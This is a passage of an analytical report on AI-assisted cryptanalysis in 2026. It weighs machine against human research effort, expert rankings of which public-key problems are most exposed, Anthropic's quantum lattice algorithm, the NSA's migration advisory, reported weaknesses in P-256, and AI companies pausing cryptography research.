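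The reviewers had other work besides attacking HAWK, since NIST had 14 schemes in its second round. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, was still encouraging people in December to try to break the schemes and to look for errors in their specifications and security proofs. NIST chose nine of them based on public comments and internal reviews, according to Moody, Alagic and colleagues (2026), in *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*. That report lists 16 authors, but the list doesn't show how many days they spent on HAWK or how much of that time went into looking for attacks.

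AI also started where people had stopped. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a particular kind of discovery would weaken HAWK, though they said their work did not affect the scheme as it stood. Pulles (2025) presented this line of research in *Hawk*, at NIST's conference in September 2025. Anthropic's model read the literature and made the missing discovery within ten months of the talk. Its 60 hours of work built on the human research, without which it might have needed far longer or looked elsewhere. People might have finished the job themselves by 2027, but there is no way to find out now.

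HAWK is therefore a poor basis for estimating K. If finding the attack would have taken 1.25 years of human research, AI did a year's worth for $80,000. If a specialist who had read van Gent and Pulles could have found it in five weeks, the figure would be about $1 million. If it would have taken a group ten years of combined work, the figure would be $10,000. These guesses cover the table's whole range of budgets for elliptic curves, from $10 million to $1 billion.

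For about $100,000, a researcher without specialist knowledge supervised an attack that the specialists had not published, on a scheme they had good reason to examine. This is strong evidence for the narrower claim that AI can add to human scrutiny, however many human years the machine work equals.

The same distinction applies to smaller cases. Olejnik describes a paper on an encryption scheme, submitted to a journal in May 2026 and published in August. Olejnik began examining it with AI that August and found a failure the same day. A reviewer may spend only a few hours on a paper, so this doesn't show that AI did in a day what reviewers could not do in three months. The reviewers did, however, approve a paper with a real flaw.

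### The runs that found nothing

METR observed that reports of AI contributions to research problems tend to favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Anthropic said that its two papers described the strongest attacks it had found so far, so their cost is that of its best results rather than of an average attempt. If a company ran ten projects at $100,000 each and two succeeded, it could truthfully report a cost of $100,000 for each successful project, but it would have spent $500,000 per success.

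Anthropic did mention some weaker results. Its model had found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and another on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent. It had also improved attacks on three other algorithms by less than a factor of ten. Anthropic did not give costs for these results or list the ciphers on which its models had made no progress. It also did not specify whether the $100,000 for AES included the first, unsuccessful runs.

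A benchmark avoids part of this problem because its creators choose the tasks before anyone knows which ones a model will solve, so failures count too. Anyone can also run the same tasks on a later model. CryptanalysisBench, the subject of Schneier's post in July, has 191 tasks. The Hacker News reports that the five models tested broke between 65 and 86 percent of the schemes in the easier group. In the harder group, they broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes.

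The benchmark still can't provide a value for K. It uses historical algorithms, and a model's training data may include published attacks on some of them. It also lacks a record of how long people took on each task. METR at least had an estimate of this for its comparison, because it interviewed two frequent contributors to the contest about their hours. Someone could ask cryptanalysts how long they spent on a sample of the benchmark's tasks, or pay a few of them to try to break schemes that neither they nor the models had seen.

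Failed AI research should be easier to count than failed human research, because a company can look up how many tokens a project used and what they cost. If AI companies published those totals for failed attacks on P-256 and ML-KEM, cryptographers would have a record of machine effort that they have never had for human effort. The companies would also need to publish the prompts, because otherwise nobody could tell a serious attempt on AES from one in which the model gave up at the start.

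## Expert judgement: does long human study protect a problem from AI?

Without a public record of failed AI attacks, forecasts of what AI will break next depend on expert judgement. Green had written a series of posts on X about the potential for AI systems to vastly outperform humans at attacking both symmetric and public-key ciphers. Schneier called the posts "rather pessimistic". On 14 October 2026, he replied that he was more optimistic because he had "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do". He said he was trying to write up the argument in more detail.

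Green had explained some of his thinking in July, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. He wrote that people had tried their hardest on the problems behind public-key encryption, but that too few had ever worked on them to be certain that no good attacks remained. He included RSA in this, and was even less confident about lattices and codes. He was more reassuring about symmetric ciphers, comparing the design of one to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. He doubted that many more hours of intelligence would untangle such a cipher, and hoped that AI would help designers strengthen theirs.

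According to Schneier's summary, by October Green was pessimistic about symmetric ciphers too. His July post suggests how he could have changed his mind without seeing a new attack on one. He wrote that using the models for research was like wading in a pond where the ground suddenly drops away, and that the drop-off was slowly moving outwards. Over five months, he had seen the models make impressive progress on problems he had set them. Anyone who expects this progress to continue has little reason to rely on what the models can't do today.

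The two men could both be right about symmetric ciphers. An AI might be far better than any human at attacking AES and still break no more than eight of its ten rounds.

### Whether a safety margin survives a new idea

A reader signing as Study4Pass asked Schneier whether the margin protects mainly against gradual improvements or also against a new kind of attack. The reader pointed out that human cryptanalysis had advanced in jumps, such as the discovery of differential cryptanalysis, and worried that AI would find a structural shortcut that everyone had assumed was impractical to discover.

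The answer depends on how the number of operations the new attack needs grows with key size. The standard attack on an n-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^(n/2) operations. The table compares it with two hypothetical attacks.

| Attack | Operations | Work on a 256-bit curve | Work on a 512-bit curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2^(n/2) | 128 bits | 256 bits |
| Invented, exponential | 2^(n/4) | 64 bits | 128 bits |
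| Invented, polynomial | n⁶ | 48 bits | 54 bits |

Someone who had chosen a 512-bit curve out of caution would still have 128 bits of security against the exponential attack, however original the idea behind it. Against the polynomial attack, the larger curve would add only six bits. The attack on HAWK was exponential, and Green noted that doubling the key sizes could in theory repair the scheme. SIDH fell to a polynomial attack. A security margin can therefore protect against some new ideas, but not against one that reduces the work needed from exponential to polynomial in the key size.

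Schneier's optimism is most justified for symmetric ciphers, because their designers can easily add a safety margin by repeating the scrambling step more times. In 2018 he imagined a version of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds, and wrote that it would stay secure unless mathematics was fundamentally different from our current understanding. He quoted the passage again on 30 November 2026.

Designers of public-key schemes have often given up some security margin for efficiency. "Over-engineering" fairly describes 128 rounds of AES, but not HAWK or the structured lattices in ML-KEM.

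Clive Robinson, who had also commented on the study, said he was more pessimistic than Green for a different reason. He argued that a cryptographic system is much more than its algorithm. Code written for the competition that produced AES was designed for speed and leaked secrets through side channels, such as the time a computation takes. Extra rounds would not prevent such leaks. Robinson said copies of the code survive in software for smart meters and similar devices, some of which people expect to use for half a century.

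### Which problems look most exposed

Schneier's post of 30 November appeared amid rumours of an AI breakthrough in cryptanalysis, about which he said he had no inside knowledge. He expected public-key schemes to be more vulnerable than symmetric ciphers because they contain more mathematics and less of what Cassels called muddle, which makes them easier targets for "superhuman mathematical research techniques". Among public-key schemes, he thought the new lattice-based ones were easier targets than RSA and Diffie–Hellman, which date from the 1970s, with elliptic curves somewhere in between.

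Schneier considers public-key schemes more exposed than symmetric ciphers because they have more structure for an attacker to exploit. He considers lattices more exposed than factoring because the security of lattice systems is "still a relatively new field of study". Only the second reason concerns how much effort people have put into studying the problem.

#### Factoring

Schneier quoted Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the messaging app Signal, for the case that factoring is not about to become easy. Marlinspike thinks that language models produce new mathematics partly by connecting specialties that no single person knows. Factoring should offer fewer such connections, because the problem is simple to state and has attracted attention for centuries. A specialist in an unrelated area who made an advance relevant to factoring would probably have noticed. He added that he was very much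 not a mathematician.

This argument suits factoring better than the newer problems. Lattice problems with random errors take some explaining, so a specialist in another field could easily prove something useful without realising it. This happened with SIDH, which was broken using a theorem from 1997. Marlinspike's reasoning also offers less reassurance about symmetric ciphers than Schneier's does. Aumasson complains that too many papers on attacking them use their own notation and terminology for fundamentally the same thing. A model that has read all of them might find connections that their authors missed.

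The centuries of attention to factoring may count for less than they seem to. The number field sieve dates only from the early 1990s, after RSA had given people a practical reason to look for faster methods. Theory also gives little reason to expect factoring to be hard. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, writes that factoring "has no right being so hard" and calls it one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need.

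A well-known property of factoring helps to explain the puzzle. With a list of a number's prime factors, anyone can quickly check whether the number has a prime factor below some limit, whether the answer is yes or no. For the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, nobody knows a comparably short proof of a "no". Factoring is therefore probably not one of these hardest problems, and it could turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different.

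#### Cook's two groups

Cook published a ranking two days before Schneier's. In his view, the schemes least threatened by mathematical discoveries were symmetric ciphers and hash functions, which turn a message into a short fingerprint. RSA, elliptic curves and lattices all had a lot of structure, and he ranked none of the three above the others. He wrote that cryptographers believed lattices could resist quantum computers, but he saw no reason why lattices should be immune to new mathematics.

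Cook also gave a reason to doubt that AI companies were hiding a way to break public-key cryptography. Proving a widely believed statement such as the Riemann hypothesis doesn't break anything, because cryptographers already assume it is true. An attack needs a new idea, and he thought finding one took more creativity than settling conjectures.

The distinction is sound, but it leaves out conjectures that turn out to be false. AI Frontiers recounted in September how an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions with a counterexample that nobody had thought of. Two days after Cook's post, news also came of an attack of the sort he had in mind.

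#### Aaronson's prediction

In November, Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of the algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early alarm came from people misinterpreting what Aaronson wrote.

On 30 November, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, described one result he had known about, a quantum algorithm that Anthropic's AI had found for the structured lattice problems behind some of the main post-quantum schemes. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Anthropic released the work soon afterwards.

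Aaronson called this a huge development in cryptanalysis but not an imminent danger. The attack needs a quantum computer, and present-day systems combine structured lattices with another method. The constants in the attack's running time are also apparently so large that it would be impractical even on a machine able to factor RSA keys, but Aaronson warned that such constants can be improved and very often are.

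Quasi-polynomial time can mean very different amounts of work at real key sizes. Running times of n^(log n) and n^((log n)²) are both quasi-polynomial, but with n = 512 and base-2 logarithms, they come to 2⁸¹ and 2⁷²⁹ operations. The second is well above the 2⁵¹² operations that an exponential attack taking 2ⁿ would need. Neither formula is Anthropic's, but they show why *How hard have we looked?* includes a warning against choosing key sizes from labels like "quasi-polynomial".

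Plain lattices apparently remained unbroken, and Aaronson expected cryptographers to fall back on them. When NIST chose structured schemes in 2022, he had asked "why dance on the ledge?" instead of accepting larger keys, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. His ranking therefore splits a category that Schneier and Cook treat as one. The split depends on structure, and people had been studying both kinds of lattice for years.

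### The argument from past study

Schneier, in ranking the public-key problems, and Marlinspike, in defending factoring, both assume that study removes the easy attacks and that AI mostly finds attacks people overlooked. If so, AI should find the fewest new attacks on the problems people have studied hardest. Ranking problems this way also requires a measure of how hard people have studied each one.

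#### More study leaves fewer easy attacks

McEliece fits this assumption poorly. It had survived for nearly 50 years when researchers published their AI-assisted attack in August. Green still listed code-based cryptography among the novel areas, so he was evidently judging it by how much people had studied it rather than by its age. But even a well-studied scheme can be open to an attack that is hard to find.

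How much reassurance failed attempts give depends on how likely they were to find a flaw. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a problem has a certain flaw, and each year of research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw if it exists. After 1,000 research years without success, the chance that the flaw exists drops to 27 percent, and after 1,700 years it drops to 15 percent. If the flaw is so obscure that each year has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, the chance that it exists is still just under 50 percent after 1,700 years.

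Long human study is thus strong evidence against flaws that humans find fairly easily, but almost no evidence against much harder ones. If AI did the equivalent of 100,000 research years, it would have a 63 percent chance of finding the obscure flaw, assuming the flaw exists. A lead of 1.7 to 1 in human effort would hardly matter against that much AI research. The calculation overstates the chances of both humans and AI, because it treats each year as a fresh attempt.

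#### AI mostly finds what people overlooked

The HAWK attack fits this description, since it came from applying known tools more thoroughly, but the structured-lattice algorithm may not. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson, who studies quantum computing, wrote that the algorithm must be a significant advance in quantum algorithms in general. If he is right, AI did more in that case than finish work that people had neglected.

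There is also a reason to expect more such results. AI Frontiers points out that an attack on a cipher either recovers the key or doesn't, so companies have the clear signal of success they need for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding what works. A company can weaken a cipher until its current model can just barely break it, train on that version, and move on to a harder one. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained this way to find only the attacks that people nearly found.

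The training signal is weaker for attacks that nobody can run, such as the one on seven rounds of AES. Green thinks the need for humans to check such results will hold back progress on them for a while.

#### Past study can be measured

Even a perfect record of hours would leave out how varied the attempts were. If one group of researchers spends 100 years on five approaches and another spends 100 years on fifty, the second has probably left less for AI to find. Marlinspike's argument depends on how many kinds of specialist would recognise a useful result, and he could not learn that from knowing that lattice cryptographers had spent 1,000 years on a problem.

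Green's author map might provide a rough substitute. It already draws on each person's other publications, and the models could also have counted how many fields those publications came from. A problem that had attracted number theorists, physicists and coding theorists would score higher than one with the same total from a single community. This would still miss people who looked at a problem briefly and saw no connection with their own work, and Marlinspike thinks a great many people have done that with factoring.

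### Why Schneier's ranking differs from the study's

On 3 December, Schneier wrote that he was surprised the US government had urged a faster move to post-quantum algorithms, because they were "all relatively new, and therefore far less cryptographically studied". Seven weeks earlier, he had linked to a study that found more research on lattices than on elliptic curves.

| Source | Basis of the ranking | Order |
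|---|---|---|
| Schneier, 30 November | Exposure to AI, most exposed first | Lattices; elliptic curves; factoring and finite-field discrete logarithms |
| Cook | Exposure to new mathematics | Lattices, elliptic curves and RSA together |
| *How hard have we looked?* | Research-allocation years, fewest first | Elliptic curves; lattices; factoring and finite-field discrete logarithms |

Schneier and the study agree about the old problems of the 1970s and disagree about which of the other two comes next.

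Ranking the problems by age alone gives the same order as Schneier's. RSA became public in 1977 and elliptic-curve cryptography began in 1985, while most research on modern lattice encryption dates from after 2005. His word "therefore" shows that he inferred the amount of study from the age of the algorithms. The inference fails if researchers worked fast enough on the newer problem to make up for its later start. For example, lattices would have received more study than elliptic curves if researchers had done 170 units of work on lattices, all in the 21 years after 2005 (about 8 a year), and 100 units on elliptic curves over 41 years (about 2.4 a year).

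If "far less" refers to the amount of work, it is hard to reconcile with the study's figures for elliptic curves. If it means a third as much work as elliptic curves received, lattices would have received 33 units instead of the study's 170. The study would then have overstated lattices relative to elliptic curves by a factor of five, and none of its alternative ways of counting comes close to that. Schneier's statement is more plausible as a comparison with RSA, since factoring and the finite-field problem together have still received more work than lattices.

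A problem's age could matter apart from the amount of work done on it, because new mathematics takes time to appear and to reach people who can use it in an attack. If 10 people study one problem for 40 years and 40 people study another for 10, both problems get 400 person-years of work, but the first is exposed to more outside ideas. This favours elliptic curves over lattices. A new scheme can be built from trusted parts, though. SPHINCS+, one of the four schemes NIST selected in 2022, was a recent design, but it is built entirely on hash functions, which Cook puts among the safest tools in cryptography.

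Most of the disagreement probably arises because Schneier wrote about algorithms, meaning finished schemes such as ML-KEM, while the study counts work on the underlying problems. Only part of the lattice work was aimed at weaknesses that come from ML-KEM's extra structure, like the one Anthropic's quantum algorithm revealed. If that part was less than 59 percent of the 170 units, structured lattices have had less specific study than elliptic curves have had in total.

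The total for lattices was an even poorer guide to HAWK, which relied on its own lattice problem. Green noted that the attack on HAWK doesn't transfer to Falcon, a related signature scheme that is being standardized, because the two depend on different hard problems. Researchers could therefore have spent decades on finding short distances in a lattice and still have done very little work on the problem HAWK relied on.

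Schemes built on old problems can also be broken without solving the problem, as with the forgery of unpadded RSA signatures that Schneier discussed in September. But RSA has been used long enough for people to find many such weaknesses and design around them, which is why RSA signatures are normally padded. People have had much less time to do this for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In that respect, Schneier is right to describe them as less studied, even though the study's total for lattices is larger than its total for elliptic curves.

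By early December, the case for the security of both disputed problems had weakened, for structured lattices because of Anthropic's algorithm and for elliptic curves because of the new doubts about P-256. Nobody had announced a faster way to factor. That fits the one judgement that Schneier's ranking and the study share, but it doesn't settle whether structured lattices or elliptic curves are more exposed.

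## Warnings issued without the underlying results

Anyone can download Anthropic's paper on its quantum algorithm for structured lattices and check it. The doubts about P-256 have no such paper behind them. They come from official notices that don't name an attack, experts' readings of those notices, and one unnamed source. Soghoian observed in early December that people were blending the two stories.

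### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic sent its lattice results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The cryptographers belong to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose attacks. CIRG lists 21 members, including Matthew Green.

In its announcement, which Zvi reproduces, Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. At real key sizes the algorithm is far slower than known attacks, and the company had tried and failed to turn it into a practical threat. Even so, the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, and the company called it "a limited signal" that someone might later find weaknesses in them. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

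The reason for the gap between theory and practice appears in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, the algorithm's running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed and n grows, this is quasi-polynomial. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k. With n = 256 and base-2 logarithms, the formula becomes 2^(64 · poly(k)), which is at least exponential in k. The group used AI models to optimize the algorithm and estimate its cost. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. On SMBlog, Steven Bellovin wrote that the attack had little immediate relevance to anyone without a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

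The result still undermines something cryptographers had relied on. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore the repeating pattern in structured lattices and treat them as plain ones. Anthropic's algorithm uses the pattern, which makes the structured problem easier than the plain one for extremely large n. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but left open whether the improvements would make real systems easier to break.

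Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the plain ones. The group took this as "meaningful evidence" that plain lattices can resist quantum computers. The strength of this evidence depends on how much effort Anthropic's models spent looking for attacks, which the assessment does not give. The group asked AI companies to share this information in future, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

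The cryptographer Tommaso Gagliardoni thought the affair had frightened people for nothing. In *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger* (2026), he accepted that the result mattered academically but objected to two weeks of rumours that had kept many people awake. On 29 November, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. He hadn't mixed in any random data, so other people found the title by the next morning by hashing likely titles until one matched. Anthropic later added the word "Galactic" to the title, a term for algorithms that would be worth using only on impossibly large problems.

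Gagliardoni and CIRG agree about the practical danger, and he praised the group's statement as level-headed. He went further than the group by calling the episode an irresponsible marketing stunt by Anthropic. The announcement is poor evidence for that, since the company played down the practical consequences. The two weeks of private review are a better reason for criticism, because they gave people who had seen the papers time to hint at them. In his post on 2 December, the day the US government issued a warning about something else, Gagliardoni worried mainly that nobody would listen to the next warning.

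### The official warning

That day the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. In a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office, it said these advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice to move.

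The agencies left out most of what a cryptographer would want to know. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*, noted that the NSA named no companies or algorithms and did not say whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. At that point, the warning might have been about the lattice papers. As reasons to doubt this, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA had written of "companies" in the plural and had left its recommendations on lattice standards unchanged.

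The next day, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian pointed out that the statement seemed to refer to the published lattice work, so it gave no assurance about the private findings. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards, but again did not name any algorithm.

Anthropic and OpenAI answered some of these questions in a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

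Both did say that they now aim to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as they had planned. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key agreement in their most important systems, and until 2035 to complete the whole move. Hurrying a migration is expensive and can itself cause failures, so the new date is stronger evidence of concern than the wording of any statement. It doesn't show how severe the weaknesses are, because a company that expected attacks to improve would also want to move early.

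### Reading the NSA's list

Most public reasoning about P-256 starts from a technical advisory that the NSA issued with its press release. The table shows how the advisory treats the main algorithms, and uses Valsorda's identifications for those the advisory does not name directly.

| Algorithms | Advice |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Move to these |
| X25519MLKEM768 | Acceptable where a system needs a hybrid |
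| P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA | Minimum for root certificates when updating older infrastructure |
| 2,048-bit RSA | May be necessary for some older systems |
| P-256, the Curve25519 family, pairing-based schemes, DSA, old Diffie–Hellman groups | Look for these when taking an inventory |

P-256 is in the last row only because the NSA told operators to check for elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521". Curve25519, another curve of about 256 bits, is there because a signature method on the list usually uses it. Pairing-based schemes also mostly use curves of about that size. Valsorda concluded that the common factor was 256-bit elliptic curves, and that these were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

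He also argued that the attack must run on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would not pose a significant threat without a large advance in building quantum computers, and the agencies hadn't mentioned such an advance.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusted Valsorda's judgement but was less sure of this reading. The NSA had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in May 2025, so Hurst would have expected the same choices in December with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, argued that the NSA's omission of Curve25519 is weak evidence about the curve's security, because the agency usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family. Garrett stressed that he is not a cryptographer.

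Hurst's objection makes the list much weaker evidence that the NSA knew P-256 was weak. Suppose the NSA would have written this list 95 times in 100 if it knew of a weakness, and 80 times in 100 if it was repeating its old recommendations. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance of a weakness at only 54 percent.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave further evidence when they wrote that the new standards rest on different mathematics from the vulnerable systems. The new standards replace RSA, finite-field schemes and elliptic curves, so the discoveries presumably affect at least one of those. The NSA accepts RSA and P-384 as temporary measures, which would be strange if it thought they were less secure than P-256. This suggests that the smaller curves are the most likely to be affected, but it doesn't rule out RSA. According to Soghoian, Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had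 received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that Prince then walked back his strong statements and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

Schneier and Bellovin reached much the same conclusion as Valsorda on 3 December, but not independently. Schneier quoted Valsorda's analysis at length, and Bellovin called it the best he had seen. Their agreement shows that two experienced people found the argument convincing, though it adds little new evidence.

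They differed more on how serious the weakness might be. Schneier thought it almost certainly did not expose working systems, though it significantly weakened the key sizes in use. Bellovin suggested that an AI system had found an algorithm "about good enough to threaten these curves". Valsorda said the words "immediate and widespread" could mean that an attack is barely practical and only a few organizations can afford to run it. These possibilities would call for quite different responses from a website operator, who can't tell from the NSA's list which one is true.

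Bellovin also asked whose secrets were at stake. The NSA wants to keep some of its secrets for 75 years or more, and an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and wait for a better attack. Such an agency has reason to abandon a curve long before anyone can break it. Most people have little to fear from someone reading their shopping history decades from now.

The hybrid in the table includes Curve25519, so the NSA permits one of the curves it tells operators to look for. The two positions are consistent because ML-KEM would still protect the traffic if the curve failed. The NSA had previously resisted the hybrid, and Valsorda took its acceptance as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency was in.

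### The report that P-256 was broken

Later on 3 December, Schneier added a note to his post saying he had just heard from "a reliable source" that someone had broken P-256, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. He said he did not know the details, which mattered. He described other things as safe for now, and he thought this matched "the collective hunches of the cryptographers".

Schneier has a reputation to lose, and three days earlier he had said he had no inside knowledge, so the source had presumably told him something he thought worth passing on. But he did not say how the source knew. A reliable source might have seen the result or only heard about it from a colleague. The source's agreement with other cryptographers' hunches supports the claim only if the source did not get the idea from them. By then Valsorda's analysis had been public for most of a day, and many people in the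 field had read it.

The missing detail is how much work the attack needs. P-256 should take 128 bits of work to attack, so an attack needing 120 bits would be a break, and so would one needing 60. A thousand machines, each doing a billion operations a second, would finish 60 bits of work in about two weeks but would need around three million times the age of the universe to finish 120.

Other events that week may only be reactions to the same warning, rather than independent confirmation of it. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced plans to move away from P-256. Google had its own contact with the government and might know more than outsiders do, but following the NSA's advice would lead to the same decision. The price of bitcoin fell sharply after the announcement, which shows what traders feared.

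int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (4 December 2026) describes a consensus that the curve probably offers much less than 128 bits of security. On how much less, int08h writes "No idea", because no public paper explained what had happened. When Soghoian updated his own account three days later, the companies and the government had still not named an algorithm. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, was telling people that they were reading too much into the advisories.

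### The pause in research

The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in late November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. In the extract that int08h reproduces, Chen warned that a breakthrough in encryption could "melt the internet", and the fields that called for care included factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. These fields cover nearly all the problems in the effort study.

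A week later, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the version of the report printed in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Google's work had nearly stopped in November. One of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

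The same people said the NSA was also considering permanent rules. These might require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users of AI could do, and require that the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the tightest US restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of encryption software.

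The report of a pause has better support than the report about P-256. Reuters had two sources, The Information and *The New York Times* had each reported part of the story, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. It is unclear how complete the pause is. Anthropic published its lattice papers at the end of November, more than a month after its pause supposedly began, though it may have done the work earlier.

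Schneier expected OpenAI's pause to help for only a few months, until open-source models caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have similar doubts. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

If the three companies largely stopped looking for attacks in October and November, their silence since then is no evidence that they tried to break factoring and failed. Giving the NSA a first look would make the public record even less reliable, because the agency could withhold successful attacks while failures went unreported as usual.

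### If the weakness is confirmed

If a paper eventually shows that P-256 is much weaker than 128 bits, the study's 69-bit frontier gap for the curve would no longer hold. Its estimates of past effort would still hold, because they describe what researchers had published by October 2026.

At first sight, the news would support the idea that less-studied problems fail sooner. By the study's main estimate, lattices have received 1.7 times as much research as the ECDLP, which has also received less than factoring and the finite-field problem combined. Schneier ranked lattices as more exposed to AI than elliptic curves.

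But with three families of problems, the least studied would fail first one time in three by chance. A reader might give even odds to the theory that past study has no effect on the order of failure and the theory that the least-studied problem fails first half the time. Seeing elliptic curves fail first should raise that reader's confidence in the second theory from 50 to 60 percent. Even if the second theory were that the least-studied problem always fails first, confidence would rise only to 75 percent.

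Those figures are generous, because structured lattices were affected too. CIRG mentions recent attacks on them that need only ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation in October of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. At the end of that month, the researchers at Bochum published a similar advance against elliptic curves. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices followed. Judging by theoretical advances, it is hard to say which of the two was weakened more that autumn. If the reports are right, only elliptic curves face attacks that matter at real key sizes.

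The difference in past effort is also too small to explain much. A confirmed weakness in P-256 would be more informative if elliptic curves had received a tenth of the attention lattices had.

The AI companies' choice of targets may matter more. P-256 protects so much traffic that a company testing its models would have good reason to start there. If it used ten times as much computing power on elliptic curves as on factoring, it would be more likely to find a weakness in elliptic curves, even if people had studied both problems equally.

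Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, but have not said whether they found the same one. If they did, two groups quickly found something that four decades of public research had missed. This would suggest that the weakness was hard for people to find but not especially hard for the newest models, in which case a few more decades of human study might not have exposed it. If they found different weaknesses, it would be somewhat more likely that researchers had missed them for lack of study, since there would have been more left to find.

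Cryptographers could tell these explanations apart only with the record of machine effort, including failures, that CIRG asked for on 30 November. The two companies could publish how much computing their models had used in failed factoring attempts and still keep the attack secret.
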